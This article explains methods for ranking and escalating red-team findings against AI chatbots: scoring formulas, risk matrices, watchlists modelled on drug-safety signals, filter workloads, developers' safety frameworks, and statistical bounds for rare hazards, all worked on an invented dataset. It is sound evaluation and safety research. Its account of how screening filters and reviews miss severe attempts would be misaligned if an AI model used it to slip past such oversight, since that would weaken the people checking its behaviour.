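Galhardo and colleagues compared lists of every length from 1 to 124 weaknesses. The danger list never differed from the frequency list by more than three weaknesses, but it differed from the severity list by as many as 23. However they prepared the data, danger had a correlation of at least 0.97 with frequency and never more than 0.25 with severity.

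MITRE included the mean CVSS score as a severity term partly to offset a bias in the data, since some vendors and testing tools report certain weaknesses far more than others. But the term barely changes the order of the ranking, so it can't offset much of that bias.

### Steep counts and flat severities

When a ranking multiplies severity by frequency, a rarer weakness outranks a more common one only if its advantage in severity is proportionally larger than the other's advantage in frequency. Within the 2019 top 25, the largest count was 20 times the smallest, but the highest mean severity was only 1.6 times the lowest. Frequency is even more uneven across all 124 weaknesses in the 2019 records, because most have very few records and a handful have a great many. Their mean severities are spread fairly evenly over a limited range.

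Averaging narrows the spread of severities further. A single record can score close to 0 or 10, but the mean of several hundred records rarely does. MITRE's formula scales these means by the lowest and highest scores of single records, so the severity factor in the 2019 data never fell below about 0.3, although the formula seems to allow anything from 0 to 1. Galhardo and colleagues treat this as an error in the normalisation, though a less important one than the difference in shape.

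MITRE defends the low scores for rare weaknesses by arguing that the list shouldn't highlight a mistake developers aren't making, however severe the result would be. That is reasonable for a list meant to help programmers drop bad habits, but it doesn't apply well to red-team data, where a low count may only mean that few people tried that kind of attack.

The formula is still in use. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) multiplies the same two normalised quantities, now calculated from 39,080 records, as did MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2024). CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) announced the 2025 list that December. It appears to be the latest list, and cross-site scripting ranks first. Nobody seems to have repeated the NIST comparison on these newer records, so the current size of the imbalance is unknown, but it will persist as long as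 counts vary widely between weaknesses and mean severities vary little.

The set of categories did change in 2025. MITRE had previously forced every record into a simplified scheme of 130 weaknesses, and dropping that step allowed it to rank four weaknesses that it could not rank in earlier editions.

### Both formulas on the invented data

Suppose reviewers rated the severity of each of the 10,000 invented attempts from 0 to 10, with at least one attempt rated 0 and at least one rated 10. The table gives each cluster's mean severity, its score under MITRE's formula, and its score under the correction that Galhardo and colleagues proposed.

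| Invented cluster | Attempts | Mean severity | MITRE's formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Insults | 4,200 | 3 | 30.0 | 0 |
| B. Cheating and petty fraud | 2,600 | 4 | 24.7 | 13.9 |
| C. Misinformation | 1,900 | 5 | 22.6 | 27.2 |
| D. Personal data | 1,180 | 5 | 14.0 | 26.3 |
| E. Encouraging self-harm | 112 | 9 | 2.2 | 62.7 |
| F. Mass-casualty weapons | 8 | 10 | 0 | 34.5 |

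MITRE's formula ranks the clusters in the same order as their counts. For E, the frequency factor is (112 − 8) ÷ (4,200 − 8), or about 0.025, and the severity factor is 0.9. Raising E's mean severity to the maximum of 10 would lift its score only from 2.2 to 2.5, still far below D's 14.0. The formula subtracts the smallest count from every count, so F, the smallest cluster, scores zero whatever it contains. If the clustering algorithm had merged F into B, E would have been the smallest cluster and scored zero.

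The correction changes both factors:

frequency = ln(ln(count)) ÷ ln(ln(largest count))

severity = (mean score − lowest mean) ÷ (highest mean − lowest mean)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Taking it twice reduces the gaps between large counts. For E, ln 112 is 4.72 and the logarithm of that is 1.55. Dividing by 2.12, the matching figure for A, gives 0.73. E's severity factor is (9 − 3) ÷ (10 − 3), or 0.86, and its score is 62.7.

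The correction worked as intended on the software data. The new score correlated strongly with both severity (at least 0.66) and frequency (at least 0.81, except for 0.55 in one version of the data). SQL injection rose to first place in the top 20 of the more specific weaknesses. Cross-site scripting, with 1,571 records and a mean severity of 5.8, dropped out of that list, while a weakness with only 18 records entered it.

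The ranking is less suited to finding rare hazards. The second logarithm is undefined for a count of 1 (ln 1 = 0) and negative for a count of 2 (ln 2 ≈ 0.69), so Galhardo and colleagues set the frequency to zero in both cases. A category with one or two entries then scores zero at any severity. Just above that cutoff, each attempt has a large effect on the score. With five attempts instead of eight, F would score 22.4 and fall from second place to fourth, behind misinformation and personal data.

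The double logarithm also compresses differences between large counts more than differences between small ones. E has 14 times as many attempts as F, and its frequency factor is 2.1 times as high. A has 37.5 times as many attempts as E, but its factor is only 1.4 times as high. Being tiny therefore lowers a cluster's score much more than being moderately small does, which is why E ranks above F here.

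None of this is a fault by its designers' standards. Galhardo and colleagues were looking for severe weaknesses among the common ones. They wrote that any significant weakness "must have at least a moderate frequency", and they knew that their list left out many severe weaknesses for being too rare. They chose the double logarithm because it straightened the frequency curve in their own data. An analyst with differently shaped counts has no particular reason to take logarithms twice rather than once. The resulting score, such as 62.7, has no unit and isn't an estimate of harm.

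Another problem with the corrected formula is that it gives the cluster with the lowest mean severity a score of zero, however large that cluster is. This may be acceptable if the mildest cluster in an exercise is insults, but it would be a serious mistake if that cluster were fraud against pensioners.

### Risk matrices and multiplied ratings

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity without count data by placing each hazard in a grid called a risk matrix. A typical matrix has five levels of likelihood along one side and five of severity along the other, with a colour or a number in each cell. The number is often the product of the two levels. Insults would be rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and mass-casualty weapons 1 and 5, so both would score 5.

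The risk analyst Tony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices, estimated in a 2008 paper that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also put a pair in the wrong order, and the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains his proof of this. Such errors can occur even when likelihood and severity are unrelated. When more severe hazards tend to be less likely, a matrix can do worse than a random ranking.

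A small example bears out the last claim. Take a two-by-two matrix in which likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and count as high from 0.5 upwards. A hazard that is high on one and low on the other is "medium", and a hazard that is low on both is "low". Suppose every hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is medium, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.065. A hazard with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is low, but its risk is 0.14. The matrix reverses every pair of one medium and one low hazard, because the product is largest when the two values are close together. All other pairs get the same rating, so the matrix can't order them. (If the hazards' likelihoods are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, these are a little over half of all pairs.) The matrix therefore puts no pair in the right order, while tossing a coin would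 get about half of them right.

Red-team data can easily have this pattern. In the invented set, whenever two clusters differ in mean severity, the milder one has more attempts. The same can happen in real exercises, where workers may avoid distressing subjects and contestants may look for quick successes.

Engineers do something similar in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working through the ways a product could fail. They commonly rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings into a *risk priority number*. A failure rated 10, 1 and 5 gets 50, and so does one rated 2, 5 and 5, although the first might kill somebody and the second is a nuisance. The thousand possible combinations give only 120 different numbers. Multiplying also treats a step from 1 to 2 as a doubling and a step from 9 to 10 as a rise of 11%,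 although the ratings only give an order and don't measure the size of each step.

People who use matrices reasonably reply that a matrix is quick, and that a group with no statistics can fill one in and argue about it. It also ranks the extremes correctly, because a hazard that is high on both likelihood and severity is worse than one that is low on both. Cox conceded, in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity are positively correlated, though he added that the opposite may be common in practice.

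Galhardo and colleagues argue more generally that people have to make security decisions, and that an imperfect metric is better than none. They accept much of the criticism of security metrics, and cite a survey of more than 100 articles which concluded that the validity of most methods was still unclear. They also admit that no ground truth exists for how to combine frequency and severity.

That defence is convincing when the alternative is guesswork. It is weaker when the analyst already has separate numbers for severity and frequency, because multiplying them discards information that a reader could have used. Most of the objections don't apply to a matrix that only displays where each hazard falls, because they concern the step that turns a position in the grid into a single rank.

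### Adding instead of multiplying

A weighted sum avoids one problem of the product, since a low value on one component can no longer cancel the others. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use one to prioritise failures found by an automated red-teaming system. A language model acts as judge and rates each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, blast radius (how far the damage would spread) and reproducibility. It also states its confidence from 0 to 1. In the experiments, the score was:

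score = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × blast radius + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

Failures scoring 4.2 or more got the highest priority, P0. The cutoffs for P1 and P2 were 3.2 and 2.0, and everything below was P3. The formula has no term for the number of attempts. Including one would make little sense here, because CART runs more tests in categories where earlier tests failed, so its counts depend on where it searched. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results don't show how often failures occur in real deployments.

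A weighted sum assumes that a fixed amount of one component is always worth the same amount of another, so it can rank a minor failure above a severe one. A failure with the top severity of 5, the lowest blast radius and reproducibility, and 50% judge confidence scores 2.7 and gets P2. A failure with the lowest severity and full marks for everything else scores 3.6 and gets P1. The confidence term makes this worse for grave hazards, because the score falls when the judge is unsure whether a set of instructions would work, and those cases most need an expert.

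Zhang and colleagues say the weights should depend on the deployment and don't present theirs as correct. They also had other models review the judge's work. The reviewers mostly agreed on whether a test had failed, but the risk scores were less stable, so a difference of a tenth of a point around a cutoff means little.

Analysts can also limit the weight given to counts. One example is the current list of security risks for language-model applications from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Top 10 für LLM-Anwendungen 2026* (2026), a German press release from a software vendor, the list gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among experts and one quarter to incident data. OWASP had collected 7,714 incidents. One entry, the careless handling of model output, fell from fifth place to tenth, and the project's leaders attributed the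 changes in the list to differences between expert judgement and the incident data. This weighting reduces the effect of anything that inflates the counts, but makes the list depend heavily on who voted.

### Putting severity first

A stricter method sorts by severity and uses counts only to break ties. On the invented data, this gives the order F, E, C, D, B, A. Misinformation comes before personal data because both have a mean severity of 5 and misinformation has more attempts. Of the 15 pairs of clusters, these two are the only pair in the same order as in the ranking by count.

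This method needs no exchange rate between severity and frequency, and it works on an ordinal scale because it only compares which level is higher. Severity does have to be scored in distinct levels, since mean scores carried to two decimal places would rarely tie and the counts would rarely affect the ranking. The highest confirmed level in each cluster is a better key than the mean, for the same reasons that means are misleading in general.

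Severity-first ordering assumes that no amount of frequency makes up for one step of severity. A level 4 harm that befalls one person in a decade would outrank a level 3 harm that befalls thousands every week. In the invented data, D ranks above B even though B has eight times the risk per million conversations. A hazard also stays at the top even if the system cannot produce it, unless the analyst checks that separately. One wrong rating at the top level can move a whole cluster to first place. The ordering is therefore a sensible way to decide what people should read first, when a mistake wastes an hour of an expert's time, but a poor way to divide a year's budget.

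### Expected harm with a range

Multiplying severity by frequency can be valid. Exposure, success rate and harm per success are all on ratio scales, so their product is an expected harm, and a tenfold difference in any of them makes a tenfold difference in risk. MITRE's product is flawed partly because it replaces harm with a mean rating that can't vary by much.

The price is that somebody has to supply numbers that may not exist. For exposure to a rare hazard, an estimate can be little more than a guess, and a guess written as 125,000 looks like a measurement. Giving a range helps. Another way to show the uncertainty is to state how wrong the estimates would have to be before two clusters changed places:

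| Invented clusters | Ratio of their risks |
|---|---:|
| F over E | 6.3 |
| E over B | 25 |
| B over C | 1.1 |
| C over D | 7.5 |
| D over A | 2.5 |

B's lead over C is too small to rely on, since an error of 8% would reverse it. E's lead over B is much safer. If every risk in the invented data could be up to three times too high or too low, the ratio between two risks could be off by a factor of nine, so the order of two risks would be secure only if their ratio was greater than nine. E and F would stay above the other four, and B and C would stay above A. The order of E and F would be uncertain, as would D's place relative to A, B and C.

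F's rank is less certain than that. If its success rate were at the bottom of its interval and its exposure were a tenth of the assumed figure, its risk would be about 320, and it would drop below both B and C, though this would require both errors together. A report should include this caveat rather than present the width of one range as the total uncertainty.

### Which positions hold

Since nobody can prove that one set of weights is right, an analyst should rerank under several sets and see which parts of the ranking stay the same. The table does this for the invented data, using the weighted sum *w* × (mean severity ÷ 10) + (1 − *w*) × (attempts ÷ 4,200), where *w* is the weight on severity.

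| Method | Order, highest first |
|---|---|
| Counts | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| MITRE's formula | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Weighted sum, 25% severity | A, B, C, D, F, E |
| Weighted sum, 50% severity | A, B, F, C, E, D |
| Weighted sum, 75% severity | F, E, C, A, B, D |
| Weighted sum, 90% severity | F, E, C, D, B, A |
| Corrected formula | E, F, C, D, B, A |
| Severity first | F, E, C, D, B, A |
| Expected harm | F, E, B, C, D, A |

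Only the ranking of misinformation (C) above personal data (D) holds in every row. In the methods that use only counts and mean severities, no choice of weights can put D ahead, because C has the larger count and the same mean severity. Checking for such pairs before choosing a formula takes a few minutes and shows which parts of the ranking need no argument.

In the weighted sum, insults rank first when severity has less than about 59% of the weight, and weapons rank first above that. Someone who reports only the 50% version has therefore put insults first by choosing that weight, perhaps without realising it. E and F take the first two places in the last five rows, so an analyst can say that these two hazards lead under any method that gives severity at least three quarters of the weight or otherwise lets it offset the difference in counts, although their order depends on the method.

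The rows shouldn't be treated as votes, because several of them use the same faulty count and can therefore agree on a wrong ranking. The inputs need varying as well as the methods. Capping each person's contributions at 10 reduced cluster A from 4,200 attempts to 1,070 and left the other clusters unchanged. With the capped counts, MITRE's formula gives B, C, D, A, E, F, which is again the order of the counts. The weighted sum with equal weights, now dividing by the new largest count of 2,600, gives B, C, F, D, E, A. Insults (cluster A) drop from first place to last in the weighted sum because two people's repeated attempts no longer count in full.

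MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026) applies the usual formula to 182 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The weakness in 11th place had only four records, and from that place down a single record could change the ranks, so the team published ten places instead of 25. An analyst with the invented data could go further and publish groups instead of ranks, with E and F at the top in no fixed order, B and C below them, and D and A at the bottom with a note that D might belong one group higher.

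## Escalating a severe attempt when there is only one

A ranking of clusters leaves out any hazard that has no cluster. Suppose only one of two thousand contestants tries to get a chatbot to explain how to disperse a nerve agent, and succeeds. Clustering can hide that attempt, and a score that multiplies severity by frequency gives it little or no weight. It may still be the most important record in the data set, so the analyst needs a rule that catches severe attempts regardless of how many there are.

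### From watchlist to decision

The rule starts with a *watchlist*, a short list of hazards so severe that someone must review even a single attempt. The analyst writes it before reading any of the data, because someone who has seen the data may be tempted to leave off a hazard because it has 300 awkward examples, or to add one because of a single memorable transcript. Levels 4 and 5 of the severity scale are a natural starting point. In the invented data, these levels cover encouraging self-harm (E) and mass-casualty weapons (F). Each entry needs a sentence describing the harm and examples in several wordings, because people who want something dangerous often don't name it.

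Before any clustering, a filter compares every attempt with the watchlist. The filter could be a trained classifier or a language model with the watchlist in its instructions. It should read the whole conversation, including the system's replies, because a red teamer can spread one request over several turns and a system can give a dangerous answer to an innocent question. It should also read attempts marked as failures, because automated judges miss many successes.

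An expert reads each match and decides whether it belongs on the watchlist and whether anything in the reply would help someone cause the harm. This check takes a minute for a flat refusal but could take an afternoon for plausible laboratory instructions.

Next, someone reruns the attempt on the same model with the same settings. One successful rerun confirms that the behaviour wasn't a recording error. Repeated failures prove much less, because an attack that works one time in eight will fail ten reruns in a row about 26% of the time. A match that nobody can reproduce should therefore go on to further testing instead of being closed.

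Finally, the analyst records a decision and an owner, meaning a named person who has to carry it out by a certain date. For the one success in invented cluster F, the record might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Watchlist entry | Mass-casualty weapons, list version 1 |
| Expert's finding | One step is accurate and hard to find elsewhere; the rest is useless |
| Reruns | 1 success in 10, same model and settings |
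| Decision | Fix before release and test related requests |
| Owner | A named member of the biosecurity team |
| Due | In 14 days |

Analysts also need to record the matches that lead to no action, and why. If the same request turns up a year later against a more capable model, the next analyst can check whether the reason still applies.

### How medicine regulators handle rare, serious reports

Medicine safety has had this problem for decades. Doctors, patients and drug companies send regulators reports of suspected side effects, far more than anyone can study one by one. Regulators look through them for *signals*, or information suggesting that a medicine may cause some medical event and that someone should investigate. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes the usual statistical method, which compares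 two proportions:

reporting ratio = share of the medicine's reports that mention the event ÷ share expected if the two were unrelated

If 20 of a medicine's 2,000 reports (1%) mention liver failure, compared with 0.2% of reports about other medicines, the ratio is 5, which is high enough to deserve a closer look. Most systems also require a minimum number of reports, usually three. This prevents a coincidence from starting an investigation, but it also means that a single report can't start one, however alarming.

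Report counts rise for reasons unrelated to danger, so regulators don't rely on counts alone. The guideline's examples include a medicine's first months on the market, seasonal vaccination, publicity about an unfounded worry, support schemes that encourage patients to report, and duplicate reports of the same case. In red-team data, a handout of known tricks encourages attempts much as a support scheme encourages reports, and a worker who fills in a template produces near-duplicates. The ratio corrects for publicity about a medicine in general, which tends to raise its reports of every event, but it corrects less well for publicity about one particular side effect.

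The European Medicines Agency also keeps a list of *designated medical events*, which its *Signal management* describes as inherently serious and often medicine-related. The agency and national regulators use this list, which they call a "safety net", to pick out reports that deserve special attention whatever the statistics show. In January 2023 the list had 62 terms, drawn from a longer list of 7,525 important medical events.

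An event has to be both serious and plausibly due to a medicine to get on the list. Similarly, an AI watchlist needs to describe severe harms to which the system could contribute. The guideline also suggests highlighting reports of deaths, but warns that giving priority to all of them could produce many false signals, since patients die for many reasons other than the medicine they were taking. A filter that flagged every conversation containing the word "kill" would have the same problem, because it would also flag conversations about crime novels, video games and how to stop a computer program.

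The European Medicines Agency leaves out problems specific to one product. An AI developer that copies this approach will need a supplement for each product, because an agent that can make bank transfers or change a patient's prescription creates hazards that a plain chatbot doesn't.

After assessing a signal, the agency's safety committee can conclude that no action is needed for now, ask for more information, or recommend regulatory action, such as a new warning in the package leaflet or an urgent restriction. Most watchlist matches would also fit one of these outcomes. The guideline advises regulators and companies to specify the decision process in advance as far as possible, and to document it in every case.

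### Did listed events get faster attention?

In 2024, researchers tested the list by comparing 919 signals about listed events with 3,601 about other events. Regulators and others around the world had announced these signals between 1986 and 2020. If people acted early on listed events, the signals about those events should have been based on fewer reports and taken less time.

They did rest on fewer reports, but not by much. The median was 15 for listed events and 20 for the others. In a random pair with one signal of each kind, the listed one would have fewer reports 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers had expected some listed signals to rest on a single report, but the median of 15 was still five times the customary minimum. The median time from the first report to the announcement was nine years for both groups. (That figure comes from the detailed results;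 the abstract gives ten.)

The quality of the reports went with a much larger difference. The researchers used a completeness score that starts at 1 and falls by a set factor for each missing item, such as the dose, the patient's age or how long the reaction took to appear. The table gives median years from first report to announcement:

| Average completeness of the reports | Listed events | Other events |
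|---|---:|---:|
| Above 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.47 to 0.80 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.46 or below | 10 | 10 |

This study was observational, so it can't show that better reports caused faster announcements. A reaction with an obvious cause may be easier both to document and to confirm.

The study is also a weaker test of the list than it appears. The researchers applied the June 2020 version to signals going back to 1986, but the guideline that recommends such lists took effect only in November 2017, so many of the people who announced these signals can't have been following it. The study shows more about how people treated events of this kind than about what happens when a regulator follows the list faithfully.

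Even so, it gives an analyst reason to doubt that a watchlist will achieve much if the records behind it are poor. Red teaming depends on its records fairly directly. An expert can't judge a reply that nobody saved, and nobody can rerun an attack properly without the model version, the earlier turns, the tools the system could use and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message). Organisers should save all of this automatically for every attempt, since they won't know in advance which one will matter.

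### The cost of screening everything

Suppose a filter for mass-casualty weapons catches 90% of the attempts in cluster F and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On the 10,000 invented attempts, the expected numbers are:

true matches = 0.90 × 8 ≈ 7

false matches = 0.01 × 9,992 ≈ 100

About one match in 15 is real. An expert who spends an average of ten minutes on each match can review all 107 in about 18 hours, which is not much time for a large exercise.

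The review workload grows with the data. A million attempts with the same mix would include 800 weapons attempts, and the filter would return 720 of them along with almost 10,000 false matches. Reading all the matches would take about 1,785 hours, or 45 working weeks. If the million contained only eight weapons attempts, the workload would be nearly as large, but only one match in 1,400 would be real.

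A second filter can reduce the reading. Suppose it runs only on the first filter's matches, keeps 95% of the real ones and removes 90% of the false ones. In the example of a million attempts, 800 of them at weapons, this leaves 684 real matches and about 1,000 false ones, and cuts the reading to seven weeks. But it also raises the number of missed attempts from 80 to 116. The saving could be smaller in practice, because the second filter may well match the same harmless conversations that the first matched by mistake.

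The length of the watchlist matters as much as the size of the data. Suppose each entry has its own filter, which wrongly flags a random 1% of attempts independently of the others. Two entries would then produce about 200 false matches in 10,000 attempts, and ten would produce roughly 950. With 62 entries, the length of the medicines list, the filters would flag 46% of ordinary attempts. The true figure would be lower because real filters would make more of their errors on the same attempts, but a watchlist meant to cover everything would still flag too many attempts to help reviewers choose what to read.

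These figures treat the 90% catch rate as known. Even if that rate is right, the filter has only a 43% chance of catching all eight attempts in F, assuming its errors are independent. A small random sample of the unflagged attempts would probably not include the ones it missed, as with the noise class.

A better check is to plant known examples in the data and count how many the filter finds. If it finds 45 of 50, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 78% to 97%. Someone other than the filter's designer should write the examples, because designers tend to think of the wordings their filter already handles.

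### Tired reviewers

An expert who has just read 14 false alarms may skim the fifteenth match. If only one match in 1,400 is real, someone reading eight hours a day would go about 29 working days between real ones, and their attention would probably drift.

A stricter filter reduces false alarms but can also miss real attempts. The European Medicines Agency describes the same trade-off for statistical thresholds. Low thresholds produce unmanageable numbers of signals and take resources away from the real ones, while high thresholds delay or prevent the discovery of a side effect. Before making the filter stricter, an analyst should check how many planted examples the stricter version would miss.

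Other remedies don't change the threshold. The planted examples can also go into the experts' queue, so that a run of misses shows a reader needs a break. Reviewers can read a group of near-duplicate prompts once, as long as someone checks that the replies are also alike, because the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Sorting the queue by the filter's confidence lets readers see the most likely matches while they are fresh, though the subtle cases will then tend to come last. Paying reviewers by the hour also removes the reason to hurry.

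### Hazards missing from the list

A filter checks only for hazards that someone thought to list. A list based on the instructions given to the 2022 crowd when it started work might well have omitted malicious code.

Red teamers and severity raters can fill some of these gaps if they can flag an attempt as severe for a reason not on the list. An expert should read each flagged attempt the same way as a match. If the expert agrees, the analyst adds the hazard, gives the list a new version number with a date and reason, and rescreens the whole data set, along with any older data sets still in use. These additions are compatible with fixing the list in advance, because that rule is mainly meant to stop people from quietly removing hazards after seeing the data, and a dated version history makes any removal visible.

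Some gaps in a watchlist come from how its entries are worded. The European Medicines Agency allows regulators to combine two medical terms if a doctor reporting a single patient couldn't reasonably have known which one to use. Watchlist entries should be treated with the same flexibility. A red teamer who asks about contaminating a reservoir might be thinking of poison, a germ or sabotage, and the attempt should reach an expert whichever entry it fits best.

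### What developers commit to

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Four of the criteria correspond closely to parts of the watchlist procedure:

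| Developer | Red-team findings feed risk models | Severe and probable risks get priority | Every key risk has an owner | Escalation procedure for incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 0% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
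| xAI | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 75% | 10% | 0% |

A risk model is an account of the steps by which a system's abilities could lead to harm. To score well in the first column, a framework has to commit the developer to revising its risk models when red teaming reveals a new danger. Eleven frameworks didn't mention this, and NVIDIA's barely did. A red teamer could therefore discover a new route to a catastrophe without triggering any action the developer has publicly promised.

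The second column is more varied. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, but not of particular scenarios. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. This closely resembles the risk priority numbers that engineers use, and probably has the same faults. None of the twelve publishes severity or probability scores for its risk models.

The frameworks do little about hazards missing from a list. Nine of the twelve scored zero for committing to look for unknown risks before release, and the highest score was 10%. Meta scored much higher, 63%, for watching for new risks after release.

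These are scores for documents, and a developer may well follow up every severe attempt without having promised to. Stelling and colleagues couldn't credit Anthropic's 2022 red teaming, for example, because a research paper doesn't show that a practice continues. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, helped write G42's framework.

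The scores also reflect the policies at only one point in time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the versions that five large developers had in force in November 2025, including Anthropic's version 2.2, dated May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, too late for Stelling and colleagues to score it, so Anthropic's row in the table describes a policy it has since replaced.

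A framework's own list of risks is not a complete watchlist. Most of the twelve frameworks cover two to four areas, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Their severity thresholds are also high. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encourages one user to kill himself is far below both thresholds, so cluster E would need a watchlist entry from another source.

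### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Its safety chapter concerns only the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Of the twelve companies in the table, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter alone.

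On paper, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* connects red-team results to risk estimates, a connection the frameworks lack. Signatories will evaluate their models with methods such as red teaming and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They will use the results to model each systemic risk, and then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. CSET also describes the findings from each step as informing the others.

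The chapter lets signatories choose the form of the estimate. They can give a probability distribution or a cell in a risk matrix, such as "unlikely" by "high", though such matrices have weaknesses.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories to the code also commit to assign clear responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the organisation, and to track, document and report serious incidents with resources that match their severity. If a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, the signatory has grounds to reassess its whole framework without waiting for the annual review.

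The measures on evaluating, modelling and estimating risk set no minimum number of attempts, so a single success can count as evidence. But they don't require anyone to pick out a single severe attempt and read it. A developer that summarised its red teaming by cluster could follow every step and still overlook such an attempt.

Developers can close this gap by writing the watchlist procedure into their own frameworks, which could give it legal force in California. Stelling and colleagues note that state law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

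## Testing thinly covered hazards and reporting the result

A watchlist can only catch a severe attempt if somebody makes one. The eight attempts in invented cluster F, mass-casualty weapons, are 0.08% of the data. If the same crowd had made 1,000 attempts instead of 10,000, the chance of getting none about these weapons would have been 0.9992^1,000, or about 45%. A 95% chance of getting at least one would take about 3,700 attempts. F is a *thinly covered hazard*, which means it has too few attempts to judge how easily the system produces the behaviour.

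### If all eight had failed

One of F's eight attempts succeeded. Suppose that all eight had failed. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with the failures, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When all eight attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 31%. The statement "no weapons attempt succeeded" would be true, but the system might still help with almost one attempt in three.

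| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Beyond about 30 failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, so lowering the bound tenfold requires ten times as many failures. Even a low bound may not be reassuring. At a 1% success rate, F's risk would be 10,000 per million conversations, half of E's but still 12 times B's.

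The bound applies only to attempts like those in the sample. Running one prompt 300 times gives a bound for that prompt, and 300 prompts from people who know no biology give a bound for such people. The bound also holds only if the judge caught every success. If the judge misses half of them, 300 apparent failures are compatible with a success rate of 2%.

### Estimating the share of new kinds

A hazard that nobody tried has no success rate to bound. An analyst can still estimate how often the next attempt will be of a kind that the data don't contain, using a method named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) credits the formula to Good's 1953 paper:

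share of new kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ attempts

This works because an attempt that is the only one of its kind would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others. A kind is much narrower than a cluster, for example requests for one particular poison. If 40 of the 10,000 invented attempts are the only ones of their kind, then 0.4% of the attempts would have been new in this sense, and about 0.4% of further attempts should be new as well.

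The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides attempts into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that grouping by wording puts paraphrases in separate kinds, which creates more kinds seen once and raises the estimate. Repeating a template lowers it. Without the 3,148 repeats that two people produced from a template in cluster A, the same 40 kinds would be 0.58% of 6,852 attempts, so the repeats made the exercise look more thorough than it was.

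The 0.4% estimates how many further attempts would be of a new kind, but it doesn't measure how dangerous those kinds are. They could all be novel insults, or one could be a route to a nerve agent. The estimate also applies only to further attempts by the same crowd under the same instructions. Anthropic's 2022 crowd could have had a Good-Turing estimate close to zero without ever asking for malicious code.

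Recalculating the estimate every evening and stopping when it looks low creates a further problem, because the team will tend to stop on an evening when the estimate is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the team looks. The method works like a bet that the probability of a new kind of failure is below some level, such as 10%. The gambler gains money on each test that shows no new kind of failure and loses some on each test that does. If the probability were above 10%, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum, so reaching it is good evidence that the probability is lower.

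They tried this on recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. Testing stopped when the bound on the chance of a new kind of failure fell below 10%, which took an average of 3,045 sessions. Using a cheap automated labeller for most sessions reduced the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The 10% threshold is loose, since it allows a new kind of failure in almost one session in ten. Something as rare as F would need a far stricter threshold and many more sessions.

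Li and colleagues let testers oversample neglected topics, provided the testers know how much more common each topic is in testing than in real use. Nobody knows that ratio for weapons requests. The researchers also acknowledge that their bound ignores how much harm each failure does, and that no amount of sampling can put a bound on the expected harm if an extremely rare event could do unlimited damage.

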